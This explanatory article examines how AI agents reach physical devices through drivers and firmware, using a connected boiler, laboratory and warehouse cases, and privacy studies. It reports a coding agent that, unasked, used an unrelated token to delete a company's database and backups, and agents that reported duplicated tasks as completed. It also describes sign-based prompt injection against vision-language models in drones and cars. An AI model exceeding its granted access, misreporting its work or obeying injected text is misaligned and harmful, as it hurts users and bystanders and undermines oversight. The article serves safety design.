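# AI agents' access to physical sensors and firmware, and why it is reserved for the highest trust levels

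## What are sensors, actuators and firmware, and what does access to them allow?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. Most agents so far have worked with digital material such as files, web pages and program code. Some now also operate equipment such as laboratory instruments, robot arms and heating systems. *The Internet of Physical AI Agents* (Morabito and Tatipamula, 2026) describes this as a move from connected devices that mostly sense and report to agents that perceive, reason and act in settings where mistakes have physical consequences. The paper argues for how such systems should be designed and does not count how many exist.

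Giving an agent "access to a device" can mean letting it look up yesterday's temperature, or letting it rewrite the program that keeps the device from overheating. Distinguishing these kinds of access requires a few engineering terms.

### The parts of a device

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a sensor as a device that measures a physical quantity and converts it into a readable signal. The quantity might be heat, light, sound or position. In industrial equipment, the signal is usually a voltage or current that represents speed, temperature or flow, according to NIST's *sensor* entry.

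An actuator turns a command into a physical effect. Motors, valves, heaters and locks are all actuators. NIST has two definitions. The older engineering one covers only devices that convert energy into motion, which would exclude a heating element or a lamp. The other, written for connected devices, is more useful here because it covers any part that can change something in the physical world.

Firmware is the software stored in a device that runs its hardware directly, beneath any operating system or app. NIST's *firmware* entry collects several differing definitions. The strictest covers programs and data that "cannot be dynamically written or modified during execution", while another describes instructions on a flash memory chip. The two are compatible because a running device does not normally rewrite its own firmware, but flash memory can take a new version between runs. A manufacturer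 can therefore update a product years after selling it, and so can anyone else who can use the same route, including an AI agent.

The agent's computer communicates with the device through a driver, software that translates between the computer's commands and that particular device. The driver lets the computer use the device through simple operations such as "get temperature" and "set temperature". Drivers work the same way in the Model Hardware Standard, a specification for connecting agents to equipment that the AI company Anthropic has opened to a first group of laboratories and manufacturers.

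A trust level is a grade that an operator assigns to an agent. It determines which actions the agent may take and under what supervision.

### A connected boiler

One example is a gas boiler that heats the water for a house and has a network connection. A temperature sensor sits on the outgoing pipe. A valve lets gas through to the burner and springs shut whenever it loses electrical power. A small circuit board runs the firmware.

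The firmware runs the control loop. In NIST's *Control Loop* entry, sensors send measurements to a controller, which compares them with a set point (the desired value) and sends signals to the actuators. Any disturbance produces a new measurement, which starts the cycle again. With a set point of 60 °C, the boiler's firmware might open the gas valve when the water falls below 58 °C and close it above 62 °C.

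The firmware also has a safety limit, which closes the valve at 85 °C whatever the set point is. The boiler has a second over-temperature limit that does not depend on the firmware. This is a mechanical cut-out, a metal disc clamped to the pipe that bends at 95 °C and breaks the electrical supply to the valve. The disc contains no software and has no network connection, and somebody has to press a button at the boiler to reset it. All these temperatures are illustrative.

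### From a model's output to a flame

Suppose the householder asks an agent for water at 60 °C. The language model responds with the name of a tool, perhaps "set_temperature", and the number 60. It cannot open a valve itself. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* explains that the model only emits a structured request, and other code runs the operation and passes the result back to the model.

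Many such tools follow the Model Context Protocol, a common format in which each tool has a name, a description and a schema that formally defines the inputs the tool accepts. The receiving program must check those inputs, so it rejects a request that has a word where a number should be.

If the request passes, the program calls the driver, which turns the request into a message that this make of boiler accepts and sends it over the house network. The firmware checks that 60 is below its limit of 85 and stores it as the new set point. On its next pass, the control loop compares the sensor's reading, say 41 °C, with the new set point and powers the valve. Gas flows, the burner lights, and the water warms. From then on, the loop runs by itself for as long as the boiler has power, even if nobody starts the model again.

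*Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (Penkov, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar path to much more delicate equipment at a laboratory in China. An agent there used a magnetron sputtering system, a vacuum chamber that coats glass with layers a few nanometres thick. From the target thickness and the recorded deposition rate, the agent calculated that each ruthenium layer needed 31.26 seconds. It wrote that time into a recipe, a short program in the machine's own language, and submitted it through one of 17 tools. A validator checked the recipe, and a workstation interpreted it. Because a Windows computer cannot keep time accurately enough, the workstation sent short sequences, such as opening a shutter for a given time, to the controllers of the stepping motors. The agent was therefore writing two levels above the controllers that handled the precise timing.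 With the boiler, likewise, the model chooses a temperature and the firmware does the switching.

Each layer in between also has to be correct. While preparing the experiment, Penkov found that the machine's configuration had swapped the labels of the argon and nitrogen valves. The agent's earlier recipes, which had run only on an emulator, followed that configuration and so were wrong for the real machine. No safety check could have detected the error.

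In this system, a successful reply to a command also gave no information about the command's effect, because the tool returned as soon as the control software accepted the request. If an interlock (a mechanism that blocks a dangerous action unless a stated condition holds) then stopped the action, the refusal appeared only in the event log. Penkov and colleagues recommend following every command with a second call that reads the device's state. Penkov owns the company that sells the control software, so there is little reason to suspect that the paper exaggerates these faults. For the boiler, "accepted" means that the firmware has stored the number 60. Only the sensor can show whether the water is warm, so an agent with permission to send commands but not to read the sensor could not tell whether the water had heated.

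### Six steps of access

The possible kinds of access to the boiler form a rough ladder, in order of how far into the device they reach.

1. **Read a stored measurement.** The agent opens a log of last week's temperatures. It might find from this that the burner lights far too often, which is useful to know. It has touched a file and not the boiler.

2. **Read the live sensor.** This adds the present moment. The agent can now check whether a command took effect, and react when the temperature moves. It can also tell that someone in the house is probably running a bath. The border with the first step is less clean than it looks, because a reading that seems live may be an old copy. In the sputtering experiment the power supplies' readings stayed stale while the supplies delivered no voltage, and the agent could not see that the plasma it needed was missing.

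3. **Change the sensor's settings.** These might include how often the sensor takes a reading, or a calibration offset, a correction that the firmware adds to every reading. This is the first step that leaves the device different from before, and it goes further than it seems to. Suppose the agent sets the offset to −15 °C. Water at 75 °C now reads as 60 °C, so the control loop, working exactly as designed, holds the water at 75 °C. The firmware's safety limit uses the same reading. It still says 85 °C, but it now acts only when the water is really at 100 °C.

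4. **Command the actuator within its safety limits.** The agent can choose any set point up to 85 °C, or switch the burner off. It can now produce a physical effect whenever it likes, and a bad choice can waste gas or leave a house unheated in January. It cannot push the water past the limit, provided the sensor reads true.

5. **Change those limits.** Raising the firmware's limit from 85 °C to 110 °C does nothing to the water by itself. It changes what every later command can do, including commands from a householder who assumes that the old limit still holds. The mechanical cut-out at 95 °C is then the only protection left.

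6. **Replace the firmware.** The agent now supplies the control loop, the limit, the conversion of the sensor's signal into degrees, and the code that answers when a driver asks for the temperature. A boiler with faulty or malicious firmware could report 60 °C to the agent, the app and its own display while the burner stayed on. The disc on the pipe would still work.

The fifth step changes a number the program uses, while the sixth changes the program. Whether a boiler has both depends on its manufacturer. If the limit is a stored setting, an agent may be able to change it with an ordinary command, but if it is written into the program, only new firmware can change it. Morabito and Tatipamula want firmware updates under cryptographic control. This usually means signed updates, which a device installs only if a cryptographic signature shows that they come from an authorised party.

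The ladder is only an approximate ranking of danger. In the calibration example, an agent allowed only to adjust the sensor can defeat a limit that an agent controlling the burner must obey. A designer who grants the third step freely because it "only concerns the sensor" therefore also grants part of what the fifth step allows.

Real systems divide access in roughly this way. The 17 tools in the sputtering experiment fall into three tiers, and a key for one tier also works for the tiers below it. Twelve tools are in the Read tier, which covers files from past runs and current readings. Four are in the Recipe tier, which lets the agent validate, upload, start and abort recipes. The Manual tier has one tool, which sends commands straight to a device. Recipe and Manual both sit at the fourth step on the boiler's ladder, but a recipe goes through a validator first and a direct command does not,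 which suggests that this step is broad enough to need dividing. The agent can read the interlock rules, but no tool lets it edit them or install firmware. The control software checks the tier again on every command, so the boundary does not depend on the agent behaving well. Penkov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has deliberately tried to break it.

The steps describe what an agent can reach, which is separate from how far it acts without asking anyone. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* illustrates the difference with two agents. One has only a calculator but may run all day in the background without supervision, while the other may have many tools but stop for its user's approval before using them. Similarly, one agent might control the burner but need a person to confirm each change, while another might only read the live sensor but do so all night without supervision. The Model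 Context Protocol recommends that a person should always be able to deny a tool call, but it leaves the form of that interaction to the application's developer.

### The claim about trust

Many designers conclude from this ladder that only agents at the highest trust level should have access to the higher steps, especially changing safety limits and replacing firmware. They would apply the same restriction to live sensors in sensitive places, such as a camera in a bedroom or a microphone in a doctor's consulting room, even though reading a sensor is near the bottom of the ladder.

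No single published rule reserves access to sensors and firmware for the highest trust levels. It is a design principle that appears in varying forms, most of them written with software in mind. Scarab's *Trust Levels* sorts agents into four ranks, from "untrusted" to "privileged". Microsoft's *Trust Score Calibration Guide* lists full access only for scores of 900 to 1000 out of 1000. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes agents that earn wider permissions through sustained reliability and lose them when performance drops. Scarab's examples of permissions cover files, networks, passwords and the like, but not sensors or firmware. Applying the principle to a boiler therefore also requires arguing that physical access should rank with or above the most dangerous digital permissions.

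The principle also assumes that somebody can find out which agents deserve the top level. If no available evidence could show that, the principle would in practice bar every agent from replacing firmware. Its importance also varies with the hardware. Where a mechanical cut-out limits the worst outcome, less depends on the agent's trustworthiness, and an operator might reasonably let a fairly untested agent set the water temperature. A bedroom camera has no part that could limit what an agent does with a picture it has already received.

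## How does a physical error differ from a digital one?

People who rank device access above other permissions assume that physical mistakes are worse than digital ones. They often are, but both kinds vary widely in severity. Physical mistakes range from leaving a lamp on overnight to swinging a robot arm into somebody, and digital mistakes range from misspelling a file name to wiping a database. It therefore helps to look separately at each mechanism that could make a physical mistake worse.

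### Undoing the action

A computer can keep a copy of its earlier state. If an agent overwrites a document, the user can open yesterday's version and lose little. Nobody can restore a sheet of metal that an agent has cut to the wrong length, or a blood sample that it has used up on the wrong test. People can replace the metal and sometimes take more blood, but this costs far more than restoring a file.

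After a physical error, even finding out what needs repair can be hard. In *Multimodal Embodied Agents*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) compare agents that operate computers with agents that operate robots. They point out that a failed physical action can change the position of objects, the condition of materials, and the tools and supplies available, without leaving a complete record of any of these changes. An agent that clicks the wrong button can often consult logged pages from before the error, but a robot that knocks over a rack of tubes has to locate the tubes before it can repair the damage.

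Small errors can also grow. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) describes how a slight error at one step alters what the agent observes at the next. A gripper that closes a little off-centre, for instance, tilts the tube, and the agent must then plan from a scene it did not expect.

But digital rollback is less common than this contrast implies. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between sessions, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works. That count combines restoring a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task and undoing an outside effect such as a payment. Undoing outside effects is rarer still. The survey covers research, not office software, where most people have an undo button. Still, it suggests that the digital advantage is partly potential, because a designer can usually add an undo with little effort but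 may not have done so.

A simple formula shows how much this matters. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, q the chance that somebody undoes it in time, R the cost of undoing it, and H the harm if nobody does. Then:

expected loss = p × [q × R + (1 − q) × H]

Suppose p = 0.01, R = 50 and H = 10,000, in any currency. If q is 0.99, the bracket comes to 49.5 + 100, and the expected loss is about 1.5 per action. If q is 0.2, the bracket comes to 10 + 8,000, and the expected loss is about 80 per action. The agent makes mistakes equally often in both cases. To reduce the loss from 80 to 1.5 by improving the agent alone, its developers would have to cut its error rate from one action in 100 to about one in 5,400.

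The formula gives an average, so it doesn't distinguish many small losses from one that ruins somebody, and it leaves out who bears them. R is also not always small for physical work. *Robotics Levels of Autonomy* (Knuhtsen, Patel and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 40% of failed picks by warehouse robots in 2015–2022 needed a person to step in. That person often had to stop the whole line, and recovery took about six minutes on average. These are analysts' estimates for an older generation of robots, but they show that a fairly harmless error can still be expensive to put right.

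### Harm that arrives before a review

The chance q covers only corrections made in time, and physical processes often leave little time. A half-completed web form usually stays as it is while a model works out what to type next, whereas a moving arm keeps moving. Chen and colleagues describe systems that carry out one segment of a movement while the model generates the next. If the model then produces a correction, part of the mistaken movement has already happened.

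Machine-safety engineers have a way to convert such delays into distances. The international standard ISO 13855 covers the placing of safeguards such as light curtains, which stop a machine when somebody breaks a beam of light. Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of Machinery* (2019) reproduces the standard's 2010 edition, which gives this formula:

S = (K × T) + C

S is the minimum distance between the safeguard and the dangerous part of the machine. K is the speed at which a person approaches, set at 1,600 mm/s for walking. T is the detector's reaction time plus the machine's stopping time. C allows for how far a hand or other body part can get past the safeguard before it reacts.

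With a total stopping time of 0.2 s, the distance is 320 mm plus C. Now suppose that the machine stops only after a language model has responded to pictures from a camera. If the model takes 3 s to answer (an illustrative figure), the delay adds 4,800 mm, bringing the total to 5,120 mm plus C. The camera would have to detect a person more than five metres away. A model that answered in half a second would still add 800 mm.

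The 2024 edition replaces C with two more detailed allowances, according to *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from the safety equipment maker Pilz. The formula is now S = (K × T) + DDS + Z, where DDS allows for how far somebody can reach past the safeguard and Z covers factors such as measurement error and weakening brakes. Walking speed is still 1,600 mm/s, so a three-second wait adds the same distance as before. The new edition also has a calculation for a moving hazard, which matters for a robot on wheels.

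Neither version covers everyone who might approach a machine. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) excludes running, jumping and falling. The 2010 edition gives no approach speeds for children and warns that they may move faster and that the safeguard may detect them later. Even five metres could therefore be too short a distance for a household robot.

According to Anthropic, an agent using the Model Hardware Standard can write a program of driver commands in advance when a device must move faster than the model can reason. Anthropic's model Claude did this to align a laser, first experimenting step by step and then writing a script that ran as a single command. The model does not review each step while such a script runs, so the device carries out any mistake at full speed unless the script includes a check that catches it.

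### Commands sent twice

Suppose an agent tells a laboratory pump to dispense 5 ml and receives no reply. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) describes three possibilities after such a timeout: the command may have failed, it may still be running, or it may have finished without the agent being able to see the result. A retry completes the job in the first case but gives the sample 10 ml in the other two.

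Not every command has this problem. An agent can tell the boiler "set the water to 60 °C" twice without harm, because both commands specify the same final state. Engineers call such a command idempotent. Equipment often also has commands that are not idempotent, such as "dispense 5 ml" and "move 10 cm to the left."

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how often agents get this wrong. Li ran nine recent models through 25,930 episodes on six simulated software services, including billing, email and deployment. When a request had taken effect and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated it in 0.5% of episodes, because they checked before trying again. When the first request was still on its way, the same check found nothing, so the models often sent a second request, and 56% of those episodes ended with a duplicate. Across the study, agents reported the task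 as completed in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate.

A more careful model cannot fully solve this. Li's proof compares a case in which the first request never arrives with one in which it arrives very late. The agent sees the same things in both cases until the late request arrives. To finish the job in the first case, it must eventually resend the request, so it will also resend it in the second. Waiting helps only if somebody knows the longest possible delay. An idempotency key is more dependable. It is a unique label on each request that lets the service recognise a repeat and carry out the request only once. When Li offered keys on every request, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

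Li tested no physical devices, so his percentages do not transfer to pumps or robot arms, but the problem does, because commands to those devices also cross networks. A sensor may show whether an arm has moved, but only if its reading is current, and the power-supply readings in the sputtering experiment were not. In Li's tests, agents duplicated requests in roughly 30% of the relevant episodes when they could look up the result, compared with 13% when they could not. Agents that could not check usually asked a human operator, while those that could trusted the check even when it could not yet show the delayed request.

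Fastly, a network infrastructure company that has built a prototype for the Model Hardware Standard, argues that repeating a robot's movement is worse than resubmitting a form, because the second movement may break whatever the robot is handling. Fastly gives no incident data and has a commercial interest in faster connections, but its reasoning is sound. A lab can't take a second dose of reagent back out of a tube the way a shop can usually refund a double charge.

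Some physical errors can't be fixed by retrying or by changing the code. Anthropic reports that Claude treated errors caused by foaming samples as software bugs, and researchers at the drug company Genentech had to guide it to recognise the real cause.

### Commands that do harm only in large numbers

A sequence of commands can damage a device even if each command is permissible on its own. Fastly's prototype therefore limits how many commands an authorised agent may send to each device, and also checks each command against the device's safety limits.

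For example, if the boiler's gas valve lasts for 100,000 openings (again an invented figure) and the burner normally lights 20 times a day, the valve should last more than 13 years. An agent that tries to save gas by adjusting the set point every minute might open the valve 1,440 times a day and wear it out in about 70 days. The agent never requests a forbidden temperature, and no single command is wrong, so the expected-loss formula leaves out this kind of damage if p counts only individual wrong commands.

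Wear can also weaken a safeguard. The Bureau of Indian Standards text lists ageing components among the things that affect stopping time, and calls for measures such as regular checks where that time can increase. If worn brakes lengthen the 0.2 s stop to 0.3 s, the required distance for a walking person rises from 320 mm plus C to 480 mm plus C, so a light curtain installed at the original distance would be too close.

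Digital services have a milder version of this problem. Thousands of permitted calls to a paid service can result in a large bill, but the bill does not make the next call more dangerous.

### People who never agreed to the risk

A physical error can affect anyone near the device, including people who never accepted the risk. A householder who connects an agent to the boiler has accepted some risk, but a guest who uses the shower is exposed to it without having agreed, and probably without knowing that the agent exists. Permission systems do not list these people or give them a way to refuse.

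Factories reduce this problem by controlling who enters. The figures in the 2010 edition of ISO 13855 are based on industrial experience and on body measurements of people aged 14 and over, and designers are responsible for adjusting them for other settings. In a home, a hospital corridor or a shop, a robot's operator cannot assume that everyone nearby is an adult with safety training.

### A digital error with the same features

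On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and customer records. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, is the primary account. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a problem with a login credential.

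Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to tell PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, to delete a storage volume. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data. The volume held the live database and its backups. According to Crane, the deletion took one API call and nine seconds, and the newest copy he could restore was three months old.

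This incident had almost every feature of a bad physical error. The harm was done before anyone could review the command. It also affected people who had no part in the decision. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that an early irreversible action limits every later correction, and this applies to software as much as to machinery.

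When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. An explanation that a model writes afterwards is weak evidence of what led to the action. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) draws a common contrast between physical actions, whose consequences can vary greatly with circumstances, and digital systems, where identical inputs produce identical outputs. The PocketOS deletion weakens that contrast, because the same delete command can be routine on one volume and disastrous on another. The agent did not check which volume it was deleting.

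Railway restored the database, according to Tom's Hardware and Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The company keeps separate off-site backups for disasters. But when Crane posted about the deletion more than 30 hours after it happened, Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. Even a reversible action can leave people without their data over a weekend when they need it.

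Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted to particular operations. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the option was not obvious when creating a token. In both accounts, the deletion through the programming interface took effect at once, but Abdelwahab said that customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it.

This kind of accident can happen without an AI agent. Eleven days earlier, another Railway customer described deleting the wrong volume with the same command (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee answered that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and the thread records no recovery. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API. This change greatly increased q in the formula without making any agent more reliable.

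Other digital errors have no such remedy. If an agent emails a patient's medical records to a stranger, the hospital can ask the stranger to delete them, but it cannot verify that no copy remains. It also cannot replace the patient's medical history the way it could replace a leaked password.

At the other extreme, if an agent switches on the wrong lamp through a network-connected socket, anyone in the room can simply switch it off. But the same "on" command could start a fire if the socket powers a heater with a towel draped over it, and the socket's software has no record of the towel.

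### Reversibility, speed and reach

Three properties distinguish these cases better than the word "physical" does: whether somebody can undo the action, how soon the harm arrives, and how many people it can affect. The entries below are rough judgements about the examples.

| Action | Can somebody undo it? | Time before harm | People it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch on a lamp | Yes, at once | Usually no harm | People in the room |
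| Move a robot arm in a shared room | Not after it hits somebody | Under a second | Anyone within its reach |
| Delete a database with a 48-hour undo | Yes, within 48 hours | Service may stop at once | All the service's customers |
| Delete a database and its only backup | No | Seconds | All the service's customers |
| Email medical records to a stranger | No | As soon as the stranger reads them | The patients concerned |

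A rule based only on whether an action is physical would restrict the lamp and permit the last three. A designer who looks at the three properties would avoid this poor result.

Physical actions are nevertheless more often hard to undo and hard to stop in time. Railway could add its undo by marking data as deleted and postponing the real deletion. A laboratory can delay drilling a hole so that somebody can check the plan, but it can't undo the hole once it is drilled. A software company can also delay almost any command, whereas an object keeps falling or a tank keeps overheating while people decide what to do.

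Agents may also be poorly tested on the skills that would help them avoid or notice physical errors. Of 64 benchmarks that Chen and colleagues examined, only five explicitly assessed whether an agent could predict the effects of an action, and only three whether it could verify the outcome. Most measured whether the agent completed the task, so a robot can score well and still be bad at noticing that it has broken something.

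A physical error often affects fewer people than a digital one. A badly controlled boiler endangers one household, and a robot arm can hit only the people near it, while deleting one database disrupted rental businesses across the United States. This difference disappears if an agent can send the same command to every device a manufacturer has sold.

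## Why is reading a sensor sensitive?

Reading is the lowest level of access, and there is a simple argument for treating it lightly. Reading a boiler's thermometer doesn't change the water temperature or any setting. An agent that can only read can't scald anyone, so an operator could let almost any agent read sensors and scrutinize only commands.

Reading a sensor is sensitive because the sensor may record people who would object, somebody may act on a wrong reading, and a camera can pick up instructions that a stranger has written on a sign.

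### People who appear in the data

A living-room camera records guests, children and the cleaner, none of whom agreed to an agent's involvement. A recording light warns them only if they notice it and nobody has disabled it. Microphones raise the same problem. A robot vacuum's floor map shows the size and position of every bedroom.

Disclosing sensor data is as hard to undo as emailing medical records to a stranger. An agent that can read a camera and send an email has enough access to do it.

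Most people understand that reading a camera is sensitive, but not that reading a thermometer is. The smart-home owners in *User Perceptions of Smart Home IoT Privacy* (2018) worried about audio and video, but several doubted that other devices posed any risk. "There's nothing that a thermostat knows except what temperature our house is at," one of them said.

### How a boiler shows that a house is empty

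Suppose an agent has only the first step of access and reads a log of when the boiler's burner lit. Whenever somebody runs a hot tap, the water temperature drops and the burner lights. On a normal weekday, it might light several times around seven for showers and several more in the evening for washing up. When the family is away, the burner only replaces heat that escapes from the pipes, so it lights briefly at nearly regular intervals, day and night.

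Electricity readings have a similar pattern. A fridge and a router use a small, fairly steady amount of power, while kettles and ovens add peaks when somebody is cooking.

Neither record is conclusive alone, because people shower at the gym or go to bed early. Combining them helps a great deal. Suppose the house is empty on one evening in ten. The burner log looks quiet on 95% of empty evenings and 20% of occupied ones, and the electricity readings look quiet on 95% and 10% respectively. (All these figures are invented.) Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, then gives:

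odds that the house is empty = (1/9) × (0.95/0.20) × (0.95/0.10) ≈ 5

The quiet burner alone raises the probability that nobody is home from 10% to 35%, and the quiet electricity meter alone raises it to 51%. Together they raise it to 83%. The combined figure assumes that the two signals are independent once we know whether anybody is home. It is somewhat too high, because a person who is asleep uses neither hot water nor the oven. But a burglar could become more certain by watching for several evenings.

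*Occupancy Detection Based on Electricity Consumption* (2023) extracts the periods when a home is vacant from real smart-meter totals recorded only every half hour, and describes its results as encouraging. According to *GREEND* (2014), detecting occupancy from electricity use is rather inaccurate when people are at home but inactive. The boiler may not even need its own network connection, because *Holistic Privacy for Electricity, Water, and Natural Gas Metering* (2020) notes that methods for picking out individual appliances from an electricity total also work, with some adaptation, on gas and water meters.

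Air sensors can reveal occupancy too. *Generalizability of Learning-based Occupancy Detection in Residential Buildings (extended version)* (Farjadnia, Eshkofti et al., 2026) used carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity readings from a student flat in Stockholm to determine whether anybody was in. The models were right about 83% of the time, and the best one did equally well in flats it had not been trained on. The flats were small and mostly had a single tenant, which makes the task easier. The 83% is also less impressive than it looks, because always guessing the more common state would have been right more than half the time.

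Combined readings can also show what people are doing. Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *PrivateHub*, put commercial air-quality monitors in two office rooms, where five people took turns typing, making video calls, writing on a whiteboard and standing with a drink. A classifier identified the activity with 82–87% accuracy, compared with 25% for random guessing among four equally common activities. The study was very small, and the monitors also measured sound levels, which may explain much of the result.

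An operator can prevent many of these inferences by passing on less data. *PFirewall* (2019) describes an app that switched off a power outlet when the owner left home. The app needed only to know whether the owner was there, but the outlet also reported how much power it was supplying. From three days of those reports, the researchers identified the use of a microwave, a kettle and a stove with 95.7% precision. When their system withheld the power data, the app still worked and the inference became impossible.

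### The DJI Romo case

In February 2026, a much more revealing set of sensors became accessible by accident. Sammy Azdoufal, who leads AI strategy at a holiday-rental company, wanted to drive his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant, to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and built his own control app. The app sent the servers a token, a digital key proving that he owned his vacuum, but they also accepted it for thousands of other people's vacuums.

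The Verge watched a live demonstration. Its report, republished as Digitpatrox's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, says his laptop had catalogued 6,700 DJI devices in 24 countries after nine minutes. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* puts the number at nearly 7,000. The total is more than 10,000 with DJI's portable power stations, which used the same servers.

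The vacuums were reporting which rooms they were cleaning and what obstacles they had met. A Verge journalist in another country supplied the serial number of the Romo he had been reviewing at home. Azdoufal could see that it was cleaning the living room with 80% of its battery left, and within minutes he had an accurate floor plan of the house. The vacuums' internet addresses also gave their rough locations.

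The evidence about cameras is weaker. Azdoufal said he could look and listen through other vacuums and had tested this with a friend. But DJI had blocked that access before the demonstration, and the live video the reporter saw came from Azdoufal's own vacuum. Tom's Hardware's *Engineer receives $30,000 for exposing a vulnerability affecting 7,000 robot vacuum cleaners* credits him with access to 7,000 live camera feeds, well beyond what he demonstrated. DJI did concede that unauthorised access to live video had been theoretically possible.

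The fault was on DJI's side. Its devices exchanged messages through a broker, a server that sorts messages into topics and delivers them to subscribers. According to DroneXL (2026), the broker checked whether a client had a valid token but did not limit which topics the client could read, so any accepted client could subscribe to everybody's messages at once. DJI pointed out that it encrypted the connections, which keeps outsiders from reading the messages but does not restrict clients the server has accepted.

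According to DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement*, an internal review found the flaw in late January, two outside researchers then reported it, and the company found no evidence that anyone had misused customers' data. DJI dates its two fixes to 8 and 10 February. About half an hour before Azdoufal showed thousands of vacuums still responding, DJI told The Verge that the problem was already solved. It later admitted that the first fix had not reached all its servers. Azdoufal doubts that DJI found the flaw by itself. Campbell (2026) reported in *DJI launches new robot vacuums with an eye toward data privacy* that the company agreed to pay him $30,000 for one of his discoveries and, in September, launched a new generation of Romo vacuums with an emphasis on privacy.

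The coding assistant made it easier for Azdoufal, who says he is not a security professional, to decode a private protocol. The effort and skill this takes had probably kept most customers from noticing the missing check. The assistant did not cause the flaw, and an app that Azdoufal had written by hand would have received the same data.

A stricter trust level for the assistant would not have prevented this either. Its user wanted access to one vacuum that he owned, which almost any permission scheme would allow, but the server gave access to thousands. An operator who grants permission to read one device therefore also has to know what restricts access to that device.

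### When the reading is wrong

Controllers and agents act on sensor readings, so a false reading can cause harm even when everything else works. In the boiler, a broken wire might produce a reading of −40 °C, which the firmware can reject as absurd. A sensor stuck at 41 °C is worse because the number is plausible. The control loop keeps heating water that is already hot, and only the mechanical cut-out stops the burner, as with the miscalibrated sensor.

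Drift introduces error more slowly. If a boiler's temperature sensor reads one degree lower each year, after five years the boiler holds the water at 65 °C while reporting 60 °C, and no single day's log looks unusual.

People can also falsify readings deliberately, which engineers call spoofing. For example, someone could cool a thermometer with a bag of ice. Researchers have injected false points into the data from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, so that a vehicle detects objects that are not there.

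The Boeing 737 MAX is a well-known example of the harm one bad sensor can cause, though it involved no AI. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes that measure the angle at which air meets the wing. Software called MCAS pushed the nose down when this angle seemed dangerously high, but it used only one vane at a time.

On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, the angle-of-attack vane feeding the MCAS software read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots brought it back up, and after a few seconds the software pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed. A false reading also set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. Other failures contributed, including poor maintenance and pilots' manuals that left out MCAS, but the software did what its designers had specified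 for that reading.

An AI agent that keeps adjusting a boiler based on one thermometer may make the same wrong correction every time if the reading is false. Its record of good behaviour doesn't prevent this, because even a careful agent may act on a false reading.

The usual protection is to compare independent sensors. Boeing's revised software compares both vanes and does not activate MCAS if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more, and it pushes the nose down only once for each high-angle event. Comparing two sensors can show that one is wrong, but not which one. With three, the controller can use the middle value, so readings of 60, 61 and 41 °C give 60 °C.

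The designer has to choose how large a difference between sensors to tolerate. The indoor thermometers that Farjadnia and colleagues used are accurate to ±0.5 °C, so two working ones can differ by 1 °C. The office monitors in Gao and colleagues' study are accurate to only ±2 °C, so the threshold would have to be at least 4 °C, and a 3 °C fault could easily go unnoticed.

The sensors also have to be independent. Suppose each of two sensors has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong on a given day. If their faults are unrelated, both will be wrong on one day in a million. But if they share a circuit board that corrupts both readings on one day in 10,000, joint failures become about 100 times more common, and the readings may still agree. An agent with permission to recalibrate both sensors creates the same weakness, because comparing the readings won't reveal the error if the agent applies the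 −15 °C offset from the earlier example to both.

### Written instructions in view of a camera

A camera also exposes an agent to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. These instructions often arrive in emails or web pages, but they can also be printed on a sign, because the model that interprets the camera's pictures can read the text in them.

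In *CHAI* ("Command Hijacking against Embodied AI"), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested such signs on vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input. Their attacker could not touch the vehicle or break into its software, but could put up a sign. The attacker could also try out signs on the same model beforehand, and knew the instructions the vehicle's designers had given it. A language model proposed wordings, and a search program then chose the combination of words and colours that worked best across many views of a scene.

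The tests covered a drone choosing a roof for an emergency landing, a drone looking for a police car, and a car deciding what to do at a junction or crossing. The table gives the share of cases in which the model produced the answer the attacker wanted, on pictures not used to design the sign.

| Task | Model | Without the sign | With the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency landing | GPT-4o | 0% | 71% |
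| Emergency landing | InternVL2.5 | 22% | 52% |
| Finding a police car | GPT-4o | 0% | 91% |
| Finding a police car | InternVL2.5 | 15% | 67% |
| Driving | GPT-4o | 2% | 82% |
| Driving | InternVL2.5 | 33% | 51% |

InternVL2.5 often gave the attacker's answer even when no sign was present, so the signs raised that rate by only 18 percentage points in the driving task. The paper's introduction gives success rates of up to 95.5%, but the highest in its results is 92.5%.

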